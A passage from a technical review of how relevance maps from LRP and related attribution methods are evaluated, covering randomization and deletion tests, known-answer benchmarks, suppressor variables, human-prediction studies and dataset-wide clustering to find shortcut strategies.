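where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, which makes the whole factor close to zero. They therefore get nearly the best possible score in the test, although they contain no information about the network. The gradients of deep networks resemble noise, so they can score well for the wrong reason.

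Binder and colleagues also argue that randomizing the weights in the upper layers should not completely change a correct map. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, whether trained or random, so the lake should have little relevance in both cases. When they randomized every layer above the twelfth in VGG-16, the lake, the grass and areas of skin stayed irrelevant, while the outline of a fish and the features of a face stayed prominent. In a residual network, skip connections also carry activations around a randomized layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of ResNet-34, the logits still correlated with the original ones, so a similar map was appropriate.

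Even without skip connections, strongly active units tend to remain important. Suppose that one group of units has activations at least K times as large as those of another group, and that a unit in the next layer receives input from both through random weights. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group contributes more is at most

$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{strong}}}{n_{\text{weak}}}}\right)$$

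where the n's are the sizes of the groups. With equal groups and K = 10, this is about 3%. With a hundred times as many weak units as strong ones, it rises to 25%. The result concerns a single unit, and the evidence that it carries over to whole networks comes from looking at maps.

These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. Binder and colleagues recommend the test only to check whether randomization has any effect on a map. Their arguments defend the positive rule less well, because Sixt and colleagues also found nearly identical maps when they left the trained network intact and chose another class. Skip connections and surviving activations cannot justify nearly identical maps for a cat and a spaniel. In their VGG-16 example, Binder and colleagues used a composite rule, which keeps negative relevance in the dense layers.

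### Revisions of the randomization test

Hedström (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, and Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, present two repaired versions. Smooth MPRT uses repeated sampling to reduce the influence of noise. Efficient MPRT avoids similarity measures altogether. It gives all the layers random weights and measures how much more complex the map becomes. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which applies the test to aerial and satellite images, defines the score as

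$$\Psi=\frac{\xi(\text{map of random network})-\xi(\text{map of trained network})}{\xi(\text{map of trained network})}$$

The function ξ measures a map's complexity, for example by its entropy, which is high when relevance is spread evenly over many pixels. The score is the relative rise in complexity, so an increase in entropy from 8 to 10 gives 0.25. A method that produced only noise would score about zero, because its maps would be equally complex in both networks. The score therefore solves the problem with structural similarity, but a rise in complexity is not evidence that the trained network's map highlighted the right pixels.

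Changing the task can also improve the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes images that each contain two objects, such as a digit and a geometric shape. One network learned to name the digit, another learned to name the shape, and a third had random weights. For the trained networks, both plain gradients and Guided Backprop highlighted the object that determined the label, and the maps differed visibly from those of the random network. Guided Backprop had failed the original test, perhaps partly because of the images used. A trained and a random network can easily produce similar maps when an image contains only one prominent object.

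Heatmaps may also be the wrong thing to compare. *Playing the network backward* represents the backward pass as a probability distribution over routes from the output to the inputs, and measures the distance between the distributions of two networks. This distance separated trained from scrambled networks even where their heatmaps stayed similar. A heatmap adds up all the routes that end at the same pixel, which evidently discards information about what the network has learned. However, we can't tell from the distance between two distributions what either network does.

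Sarpong and Commey call the two randomization tests necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be useless for a practical task. A map that changes with the weights depends on the network in some way, but it may still show the wrong inputs as important.

### Deleting inputs in order of relevance

Deletion tests leave the network as it is and alter the input. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned*, extended the pixel-flipping test of Bach and colleagues to photographs. They replaced small square regions with random values, starting with the most relevant region, and recorded the class score after every step. Their measure is the average drop in the score over L steps:

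$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\big)$$

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, and the result is averaged over many images. LRP produced larger drops than gradients or deconvolution, an older method that projects activations back to the image.

Newer studies usually also delete inputs in the opposite order. Suppose a class score of 10 falls to 4, 3 and 2 when the most relevant regions are deleted first, and to 9, 8 and 2 when the least relevant are deleted first. The average drops over the four measurements, including the starting score, are 5.25 and 2.75. The difference of 2.5 measures how well the map separates important regions from unimportant ones.

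Lee and Millan Arias ran this test on a vision transformer and on VGG-16, replacing parts of the images with blurred copies. They computed LRP for VGG-16 with the Zennit software library. SmoothGrad, one of the alternatives, averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image.

| Network and method | Drop, most relevant first | Drop, least relevant first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, AttnLRP | 1.78 | 0.33 | 1.46 |
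| Vision transformer, Integrated Gradients | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Vision transformer, random order | 0.88 | 0.90 | −0.02 |
| VGG-16, LRP | 2.72 | 1.02 | 1.69 |
| VGG-16, SmoothGrad | 2.87 | 1.37 | 1.50 |
| VGG-16, random order | 2.40 | 2.40 | 0.00 |

AttnLRP has a very large lead on the vision transformer, where gradient times input did no better than a random order. This is strong evidence that the AttnLRP rules improve on the plain gradient in this architecture. The result for VGG-16 is less clear. Random deletions caused almost nine tenths of the drop that LRP achieved, and SmoothGrad was better than LRP at finding the pixels whose removal did most harm. LRP scored higher overall only because it was better at finding pixels whose removal did little harm.

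### Unnatural inputs and retraining

The large drop from random deletions points to a weakness of these tests. A photograph with hundreds of blurred or grey spots is unlike the training images, so the output may fall because the picture is damaged, not because important evidence is missing. Comparing the two orders reduces this problem, since both damage the same number of pixels, but does not remove it, because altering a patch across the edge of an object can create a much stranger picture than blurring a patch of sky. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that deletion makes images partly implausible and that the choice of replacement affects the result.

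Sara Hooker and others proposed retraining as a remedy. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes the procedure, called RemOve-And-Retrain. Researchers remove a fixed percentage of the most relevant pixels from all the training images and train a new classifier on the damaged images. Because the new network has learned from such images, a fall in accuracy means the removed pixels contained information it could not get from the remaining ones.

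Retraining, however, changes the network being tested. Suppose two features always have the same value and the original network uses only the first. A correct map gives all the relevance to that feature. After it is removed, the new network learns to use the other feature and the accuracy stays the same, so the correct map fails the test. Retraining measures which information in the dataset is irreplaceable, whereas a general account has to describe what one particular network uses.

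### Deletion tests on language models

For text, the most direct comparison is to remove each word on its own and measure how the output changes. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, did this with BERT, a transformer with 12 layers, on short review sentences (SST) and full film reviews (IMDB). They compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, the method of Ali and colleagues that treats attention weights as constants. Attention rollout, another method in the comparison, multiplies the attention weights of successive layers. The table shows how well each method's scores correlate with the effects of single removals, and how large a difference between the two deletion orders it achieves:

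| Method | SST: correlation | SST: difference | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single removals | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

Both versions of LRP do far better than the other methods in the deletion test. On the long reviews, they do about twice as well as ranking words by the measured effect of removing each one alone. If a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", removing either word may change little because the other remains, so both get low scores from single removals. The deletion test removes many words in succession, so it matters there that both words support the same verdict. The low correlations of around 0.25 therefore don't necessarily mean that the relevance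 values are wrong, but they do mean that a relevance value is a poor guide to the effect of deleting that one word.

You et al. attribute part of the mismatch to the softmax rule. Skipping it, as CP-LRP does, improved the correlation most in the middle and later layers. They also found that the relevances assigned by AttnLRP's half rule depend on the order of multiplication. For example, the product of 2, 3 and 4 is 24. If the network multiplies 2 and 3 first, the inputs get relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. Equal shares would be natural, because setting any one input to zero changes the output by 24.

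To test how much this matters in practice, they built two small, equivalent attention networks without softmax, which used the same weights but multiplied in a different order. The two networks' AttnLRP maps correlated at only 0.79, and neither map correlated appreciably with the effects of single removals. Integrated Gradients gave identical maps for both networks, but these correlated negatively with those effects (−0.37), so consistency between equivalent networks did not make the maps accurate. In ordinary transformers, the softmax between the multiplications prevents such a reordering, so the example may exaggerate the problem.

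In a more practical test, Tan and colleagues altered highly ranked parts of the input in 60 cases where a language model had failed. Both AttnLRP and CP-LRP led to a fix in every case, while gradients failed to do so in some. The two LRP methods differed only marginally.

The difficulty of such a test depends on the task. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested a relative of LRP that borrows its treatment of the softmax from AttnLRP. They set the embeddings of selected tokens in Llama 3.1-8B to zero and calculated a score that combined the damage from removing the top tokens with the performance from keeping only those tokens. On questions whose answer is in a supplied paragraph, their method scored 74.78, while averaging the attention weights scored 72.40. On film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words, their method scored 30.17 and averaging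 scored 11.53. A good result on questions with a single decisive passage is therefore weak evidence for an elaborate method. Jantsch and colleagues also warn that setting values to zero may create unnatural inputs.

### Relevance that belongs to a word's position

Transformers need extra information about token order, because attention by itself treats the tokens as an unordered set. Some models add a position vector to each word vector. Many recent language models instead use rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (*Revisiting LRP*, 2025) point out that earlier LRP rules for transformers gave no relevance to this positional information.

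In models that add the two vectors, the omission breaks conservation. If E is an entry in the word vector, P the corresponding entry in the position vector, and R the relevance of their sum, the epsilon rule gives the position

$$R_P=\frac{P}{P+E+\varepsilon}\,R$$

Earlier methods reported only the word's share of the relevance and dropped the rest. For rotary encoding, Bakish and colleagues treat each layer's rotation as an additional input and assign it half the relevance of the rotated query plus half that of the rotated key. They then score each token by adding its positive relevance to the positive relevance of its positions in all layers.

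Their test adds tokens in order of relevance and measures how quickly the model's output recovers, with higher numbers being better:

| Model and task | AttnLRP | Position only | Word and position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B, film reviews | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 |
| Tiny-Llama, film reviews | 0.803 | 0.788 | 0.806 |
| Llama 3-8B, multiple-choice questions | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 |
| Llama 3-8B, next token | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.562 |

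The combination is best in every row, though by small margins. More surprisingly, relevance from position alone comes close to AttnLRP, and even beats it on multiple-choice questions. The model may still use what the words are, because the positional relevance of the word "awful" counts towards "awful" in the ranking, and the test then adds the word and its position together. To find out whether position itself mattered, one would have to move words instead of adding or deleting them.

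How positional relevance is summed also matters. When Bakish and colleagues did not treat each layer separately, the score for Llama 2-7B fell from 0.796 to 0.759, lower than AttnLRP scored without any positional relevance. The final relevance score also discards negative values, so it does not conserve relevance, even though the underlying rules do.

In vision transformers, the new method scored almost four points higher on average, across three model sizes, at identifying patches the network could do without. When the most relevant patches were removed first, it did slightly worse than AttnLRP in half of the comparisons. There is good evidence that earlier rules lost something, because for models with added position vectors the loss follows directly from the arithmetic. It is harder to judge from these scores how much the loss matters for understanding a model.

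### Tasks with known answers

Experimenters can test relevance maps without damaging the inputs by building a task in which they know where the decisive information is. Arras, Osman and Samek (2022) built *CLEVR-XAI*, a benchmark of computer-generated scenes with several simple objects and a question about each scene. For a question such as "What colour is the small metal cube?", the cube is the correct region. Using questions that the network had answered correctly, they measured what share of the total relevance and what share of the most relevant pixels fell inside the correct region. LRP was among the most accurate methods.

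The benchmark is harder than the bounding-box test of Kohlbrenner and colleagues, because a map that highlights every prominent object gets a poor score. But the benchmark only checks location. The correct region is the same for a question about the cube's material as for one about its colour, although the network has to use a different property. The maps for both questions can therefore be right by this standard without showing how the two computations differ.

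Question answering on ordinary text allows a similar test when the answer is a passage from the text. Lee and Millan Arias report that Achtibat and colleagues found the most relevant token inside the answer in 94% of cases with AttnLRP. Using their own software, Lee and Millan Arias got about 95% for the language model Flan-T5 and 94% for RoBERTa, even though they used the special attention rules only for Flan-T5. The figures rose to about 99% and 97% when they compared the maps with the models' actual answers, right or wrong. This comparison is fairer because a map should explain the answer the model gave. However, these models work by selecting a passage, so high relevance within that passage is unsurprising. The test does not measure why the model selected that passage and not another, which an auditor would want to know.

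In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and others added an artificial signal, such as a small tag, a stripe or a blurred background, to the training images of one class and confirmed that the trained network relied on it. They then examined whether explanations would alert a user who did not know what to look for. The maps should highlight a tag when it is present, but the maps of ordinary images should also look suspicious. When a normal network is given a tagged image, its map should not falsely suggest that it relies on the tag.

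The explanations did badly on these criteria, especially with the blurred background, and they sometimes suggested that a normal network relied on the planted signal. The study examined gradient-based attributions such as Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, so the exact results may not apply to LRP. The difficulty with blur still applies, because blur is a property of a whole region, and relevance on the background looks much the same whether the network responds to the blur, the colour or the scenery. Researchers have used LRP to find shortcuts in real datasets, but these were mostly visible objects or marks.

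### Inputs that cancel noise

Even in a task with a known answer, people can disagree about what the correct map is. A suppressor variable is an input that has no relation to the label but helps a model to remove noise from another input. Stefan Haufe and others drew attention to the problem in 2014, in a paper on interpreting the weights of linear models in brain imaging. Suppose that y is the quantity to predict, n is random noise independent of y, and a model receives two inputs:

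$$x_1=y+n,\qquad x_2=n$$

The best model is f = x₁ − x₂, which always equals y. The second input contains no information about y, yet the model needs it. For y = 1, LRP gives these results:

| Noise | Inputs | Basic rule | Positive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 3 | (4, 3) | (4, −3) | (1, 0) |
| n = −3 | (−2, −3) | (−2, 3) | (0, 1) |

The output is 1 in both cases, but the relevance of x₂, the suppressor, changes from −3 to 3 under the basic rule. The positive rule assigns x₂ no relevance in the first case and all of it in the second. Someone who saw only the second case would probably conclude that x₂ is evidence for y.

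Wilming, Kieslich and others (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for many popular methods in a similar two-variable task. Most of the methods assigned importance to the suppressor. The researchers regard this as a failure because users take importance to mean that a feature is related to the label. A doctor, for example, might look for a link between x₂ and a disease where none exists.

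A defender of LRP can reply that the model does use x₂. With n = 3, setting x₂ to zero changes the output from 1 to 4, so a map that gave x₂ no relevance would be wrong about the model. This seems right if the aim is to explain the network. The relevance of x₂ is also a warning about new inputs, because the model's predictions would get worse if replacing a sensor made the noise in x₂ independent of the noise in x₁. But the reply works only if readers understand relevance as a fact about the model's calculation and know that the two inputs cancel, which a list of separate relevance values does not show.

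### What a correct map would establish

A map that passed all these tests would change with the network's weights, rank the inputs correctly for deletion and highlight the right object. It would support predictions about the network's output on copies of the image it was made for with parts removed, as long as they were removed the same way as in the test.

Predictions about other changes would still be uncertain, because even a correct ranking of the inputs does not show how they combine. The AND and OR networks, for example, had identical maps.

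A correct map also does not show how the network responds to features that are missing from the image. If a classifier relies on a watermark, the map of an image without the watermark may not reveal this. Suppose the watermark appears in 5% of a dataset and every map is perfect. The probability that 50 randomly chosen images include no watermark is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If none of the available images contain the watermark, examining more maps will not reveal the problem, but the network may still respond to the watermark after release.

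A single correct map can, however, refute a general claim. If deleting a watermark that the map marks as highly relevant changes the image's classification, the claim that the network ignores watermarks is false. To claim that the network relies on watermarks in general, a researcher would have to add and remove them in many images of different kinds.

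## Experiments on whether the maps help people predict a network

Even a correct map helps explain a network's overall behaviour only if people can use it to predict what the network will do with other inputs. Researchers can test this by showing people maps for some images and asking them to predict the network's output for others. Few such experiments have used LRP, and the most direct one found only a small benefit.

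### Training people to predict a network

In the training phase, participants see a series of images with the network's output for each one, and some participants also see a map. In the test phase, they predict the network's output for new images. A participant scores a point for matching the network's output, even when that output is wrong, so recognising what an image shows isn't enough.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, argue that the maps should be absent from the test phase. Otherwise an explanation that merely encoded the network's answer would get a perfect score without teaching anyone how the network works. They measure usefulness as a ratio of two accuracies:

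$$\text{Utility-}K=\frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x)=f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x)=f(x)\big)}$$

Here f(x) is the network's output, ψ⁽ᴷ⁾ is the answer of a person who trained on K images with maps, and ψ⁽⁰⁾ is the answer of a person who trained on the same images without them. If people are right 60% of the time without maps and 72% with them, the utility is 1.2. Colin and colleagues also gave one group maps unrelated to the network, to check whether any map makes people look more carefully.

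### LRP maps of cats and horses

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, used this design with LRP. They retrained a VGG-16 classifier to detect 20 kinds of object in the Pascal VOC photographs and computed the maps with the alpha-beta rule (α = 2, β = 1). The 64 participants, who had a technical background, predicted for each of 14 test images whether the network would detect a cat (or, in half of the cases, a horse).

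Participants saw each test image alongside 12 similar training images and the network's results on them: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half the participants also saw LRP maps of these examples, but nobody saw a map of the test image. The researchers separately varied whether participants saw the network's classification scores.

Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045). This is less than one additional correct answer over 14 images. The gain is 0.12 on the normalised scale of Mayne and colleagues, near the bottom of the range they found for written explanations, although the tasks are very different. Showing the classification scores made no significant difference, and neither maps nor scores made participants more confident.

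Participants did worst when the network had made a mistake. Across all groups, they predicted 79.4% of the correct detections, but only 46.9% of the false alarms and 36.7% of the misses. In their conclusion, Alqaraawi and colleagues give higher figures for the errors, 49.2% and 43.8%, which fit the overall results if they describe only the participants with maps. Accuracy on misses would then have risen from about 30% without maps to 44% with them, while accuracy on correct detections hardly changed. The maps would be more useful than they appear from the average, but the researchers warn that their design does not support conclusions about separate kinds of outcome.

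The choice of test images also makes the overall accuracy hard to interpret. The images included six correct detections, four false alarms and four misses, but none in which the network had correctly found nothing. Someone who always answered "yes" would have been right in 10 of 14 cases, or 71%, which is higher than either group's accuracy. Participants had no way of knowing this, but an accuracy of 60.7% is still weak evidence of understanding.

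### What participants noticed

Alqaraawi and colleagues also asked participants which features the network was sensitive to. They divided the answers into features a map could highlight, such as ears or legs, and general properties, such as colour, background or image quality. Features a map could highlight made up 83.9% of the answers from participants with maps and 54.6% from those without. For horses, participants with maps mentioned the legs, outline, tail and belly much more often.

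The maps clearly influenced what participants believed about the network, but those beliefs were not necessarily correct. LRP maps can highlight contours whichever class the user chooses, so participants who mentioned the outline may have learned something about LRP rather than the network.

Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest several reasons why noticing features helped so little with prediction. A map does not show how far the score would fall if a feature were missing, or whether two features interact. It can't assign contrast or lighting to particular pixels, and it may distract people from such properties. The maps for animals the network missed were also nearly empty, so they showed little of what would have led it to recognise the animals.

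### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues ran a larger series of experiments with 1,150 participants and three tasks. In the first, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a network classified leaves from two plant families that people could not easily tell apart by shape. The third used ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, and two classes it often confused, kit fox and red fox. In the first and third tasks, half of the images were ones the network had misclassified.

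Each participant completed three rounds of five training images and seven test images. LRP was not among the six methods, but gradient times input, the counterpart of its basic rule, was. Grad-CAM, another of the methods, produces a coarse map from a late convolutional layer, and occlusion measures how much the score drops when a patch is covered. The table gives the overall utility, where 1 means no improvement over training without maps:

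| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

On the wolf task, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly improved people's predictions of the network's answers. In the last round, people who had trained with Grad-CAM predicted 84.1% of the answers correctly, compared with 62.9% for those without maps. On the leaf task, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave significant improvements. No method helped on the fox task, and gradient times input gave no significant improvement on any task.

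Colin and colleagues considered three explanations for the failure with the foxes. One was that the maps were unfaithful, but their scores in a deletion test did not explain the failure. Across the other two tasks, methods with better deletion scores were, if anything, slightly less useful to people, so LRP's good results in deletion tests are not evidence that people can learn from its maps. Another explanation was that the maps were too complex, but a complexity measure based on file compression did not separate the foxes from the other tasks.

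The third explanation fitted best. An attribution map shows people where to look but not what the network responds to there. With the wolves, knowing the location was almost enough, because relevance on the snow and not on the animal reveals the rule. But if a map of a fox highlights the ears, people still don't know whether the network responds to pointed, round, narrow or broad ears. Colin and colleagues estimated how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes would look to a person, and found that maps were less useful the more similar these regions were. This is plausible, but the comparison rests on only three pairs of classes, which also differed in other ways.

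### Judging a prediction from its own map

In other studies, participants can see the map while they answer questions about the image it belongs to. These studies are easier to run, but they do not test whether people can apply what they learned to a new image.

In *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues (2024) asked 139 people to judge whether a network, either AlexNet or VGG-16, had classified photographs correctly. Participants saw each photograph with its correct label and an explanation, but not the network's answer. They were right 58.3% of the time with LRP, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They scored between 53.2% and 60.3% with the other heatmap methods, and 69.8% with a list of the network's confidence scores.

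With LRP, participants recognised 74.8% of the correct classifications but only 41.7% of the wrong ones, so they accepted most of the network's mistakes. An LRP map that highlights the main object in a photograph looks reassuring even if the network has misnamed the object. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show that the maps caused this trust. People may simply expect a classifier to be right, as they seem to have done in the experiment with cats and horses.

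In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues compared LRP with concept relevance propagation (CRP), an extension that shows what individual hidden channels respond to. They trained one VGG-16 network to rely on a black border around the image and a second to ignore it. Cropping the border lowered the class score by 31.2% on average in the first network and by 0.3% in the second. Five groups of 25 people, each assigned one of five explanation methods, saw explanations from both networks and judged whether the border had affected the result.

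Participants were right 56.6% of the time with LRP and 80.9% with CRP, yet they rated LRP among the clearest methods and CRP as the least clear. Those who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident but did worst, so people's own impressions are a poor measure of what they have understood.

CRP's lead fits the idea that people need to know what the network responds to, as well as where. But the CRP group also had much more information: four separate maps, example images for each concept and suggested names. The experiment doesn't show which of these helped. The participants also knew that the question was about the border, whereas an auditor usually has to discover which feature to ask about.

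In *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods*, Dawoud, Samek and colleagues (2023) gradually uncovered 102 images, starting with the pixels that LRP or another method ranked highest, and asked people to name the object. People did about equally well with LRP, occlusion and a network designed to be interpretable. This shows that the highlighted pixels contain recognisable parts of the object, but participants never had to predict what the network would do.

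### Language models as readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use a language model as the predictor instead. *ALMANACS* (2023), one such test, still calls human evaluation the gold standard. Like the design of Colin and colleagues, it withholds the explanation of the test question, so the predictor has to generalize from other examples.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) instead trains a network with the same architecture as the model to imitate the model's answers, and supplies the most important input features during testing as well as training. The selection of features can reveal the model's answer, although the paper argues that they add no information because they are already in the input. If a review contains both "dull" and "superb", and the explanation of the model's verdict lists only "superb", the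 verdict was probably positive.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about the same passage of text. GPT-5-mini predicted how a smaller language model would answer the second question, with or without an explanation of its first answer. The attributions came from a method that alters the input and measures the change in the output, not from LRP. Naming the most important sentence raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 9.9 to 16.9 percentage points, depending on the model. Naming the most important token changed it by between −1.1 and 0.6 points.

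This matters for LRP because its maps of language models usually assign relevance to single tokens. These values can be added up for each sentence, so the test would be easy to repeat with sentence-level relevance. However, the gains may not come from knowledge about the model. Hong and Roth found that one model's written reasoning also helped the predictor with other models, so much of the benefit came from information about the passage and the question. When they trained a small model on the explanations, the advantage of the attributions did not reliably carry over.

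In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues found a more basic problem. They had language models predict the output of text classifiers, using test sets in which half of the classifier's answers were wrong. A predictor that always gave the true label would score 50%. On several datasets, the language models scored above 70% when given the class names but no examples or explanations. They must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors, presumably because the same texts are hard for both.

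For three of the four language models, explanations brought only small gains. Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1" did not solve the problem, because an explanation can then score well just by revealing what the labels mean. An artificial explanation that revealed only the labels' meanings beat all the genuine concept-based methods. Poché and colleagues did not test LRP. Their predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger models may make better use of explanations.

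### What a poor result can mean

These experiments measure whether an explanation helps a particular reader, not whether it is true. A list of a network's weights is accurate but of little use. A method that highlighted the background of every image would help people predict the biased wolf classifier but mislead them about any network that relies on the animal. Testing the same method on two networks with different strategies, as in the border experiment, guards against mistaking such a method for an accurate one.

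A defender of LRP can therefore object, with some justification, that poor results may be due to the display, the training or the task. Alqaraawi and colleagues chose test images with middling scores because their pilot studies had shown that images near the detection threshold were almost unpredictable and those with high scores were easy. They gave participants 12 examples per image, while Colin and colleagues gave theirs 15 training images in all. *VisionLogic* (2025) adapts Colin and colleagues' design to concept-based explanations and doubles the number of training images to 30.

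But the same kinds of heatmap worked well for the wolves and failed for the foxes, so the display cannot be the whole problem. Lack of expertise is not an obvious explanation either, because Labarta and colleagues found no significant effect of experience with machine learning. If maps help only after long training, or only when the answer depends on location, that limits what they can contribute to a general account.

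A better defence of LRP is that the result may depend on the propagation rule. Alqaraawi and colleagues mention only the alpha-beta rule, under which relevance tends to converge. Participants may have learned little about how the network detects cats because the maps contained little information specific to cats. Repeating the experiment with a composite rule, and with a control group that sees maps for the wrong class, would help to separate the limits of this rule from those of relevance maps in general.

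## Surveys of relevance maps across whole datasets

A participant in an experiment sees perhaps a dozen relevance maps, but software can compute one for every image in a dataset and search them all for patterns. Such a survey can reveal network behaviour that nobody thought to look for. The findings depend on how the researcher combines the maps.

### Averaging

The simplest summary is an average map, the mean relevance at each pixel position over all images of a class. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues computed these averages for the 20 object classes of the Pascal VOC photographs, after stretching the maps to a common shape. They compared a convolutional neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model for which LRP also has rules. The Fisher vector classifier summarises small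 image patches within eight fixed areas of the picture and passes the result to a linear classifier.

The Fisher vector model's average map for boats showed most of the relevance along the bottom of the picture, because the model recognised boats by the water. For horses, relevance was concentrated at the bottom and in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carry a source tag, a line of text from the website that supplied them. The neural network's average maps were much less informative, mostly showing a patch near the centre. Its individual maps of ships highlighted the wheelhouse in one picture, the sails in another and the bow in a third, so averaging them mainly shows where photographers tend to place ships.

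Averaging by pixel therefore works only for features that stay in the same place, and even then it can hide different strategies. Suppose one network relies entirely on the tag in half of its horse images and entirely on the horse in the other half, while a second network splits relevance equally between the tag and the horse in every image. For both networks, the tag and the horse each receive half the relevance on average. Erasing the tags would remove all the evidence from half of the first network's images, but only half the evidence from each of the second's.

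Relevance scores are easier to average for text because occurrences of the same word can be matched. Arras and colleagues ranked the words in film reviews this way, but the ranking did not capture how context affects a word's relevance.

For images, researchers can do something similar if they know which objects to track. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied networks learning to play the video game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. They measured the relative relevance of each object:

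$$r=\frac{R_o/R}{A_o/A}$$

Here R_o and A_o are the object's relevance and area, and R and A are those of the whole frame. A ball that covers 1% of the frame and receives 10% of the relevance has a score of 10. Over six training runs, relevance rose first on the ball and a little later on the paddle. After about 40 of the 200 training epochs, it began rising at the sides of the wall, where skilled players dig a tunnel to get the ball behind the bricks. The same recorded frames were used at every stage of training, so the change must come from the networks and not from the games they played.

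But researchers can only use this kind of average to check something they have already thought to measure. Lapuschkin and colleagues also compared the relevance outside and inside each object's bounding box. Clustering the maps revealed that the neural network had learned a shortcut outside the box for aeroplanes. The ratio of outside to inside relevance was low for this class, which on its own suggests that the network relied on the aeroplane.

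### Clustering the maps

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in the same paper, sorts maps into groups instead of averaging them. It has the following steps:

1. Compute a relevance map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to a common size. Lapuschkin and colleagues added up relevance within the cells of a 20-by-20 grid, and got similar results with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50.
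3. Link each map to the k maps most similar to it, where k is the logarithm of the number of maps. The result is a graph, with a matrix W whose entry w_ij is 1 if either map i or map j counts the other among its nearest neighbours, and 0 otherwise.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian matrix and look for a sudden jump between them, called an eigengap.
5. Assign the maps to clusters with a standard algorithm, and inspect examples from each cluster.

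The Laplacian is

$$L=D-W$$

where D is a diagonal matrix containing the sum of each row of W. The number of zero eigenvalues of L equals the number of groups with no links between them. Take four maps, with one link between the first two and another between the last two. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Real groups usually overlap a little. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the second map to the third, the eigenvalues become about 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10. Only one of them is exactly zero now, but the large jump after the second still indicates two groups. (In practice, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised Laplacian, which allows comparisons between classes of different sizes.)

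The researchers also used t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together on a plane, for a visual check. The eigengap helps researchers choose which classes to examine more closely without reading thousands of maps, but it doesn't show whether a cluster is a problem.

### Horses and aeroplanes

Lapuschkin and colleagues first applied SpRAy to the horse images. The Fisher vector model's maps formed four clusters. One had relevance on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the source tag, one for upright photographs and one for wide ones. Clustering the photographs themselves or the neural network's maps produced no such groups. The pattern therefore came from how the Fisher vector model used the images.

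Shortcuts like this are often called Clever Hans strategies, after a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language. The shortcut could not be detected from accuracy, because the two models scored about the same on horses. Their average precision, which measures how well a model ranks images with horses above the others, was 80.5% for the Fisher vector model and 81.6% for the network.

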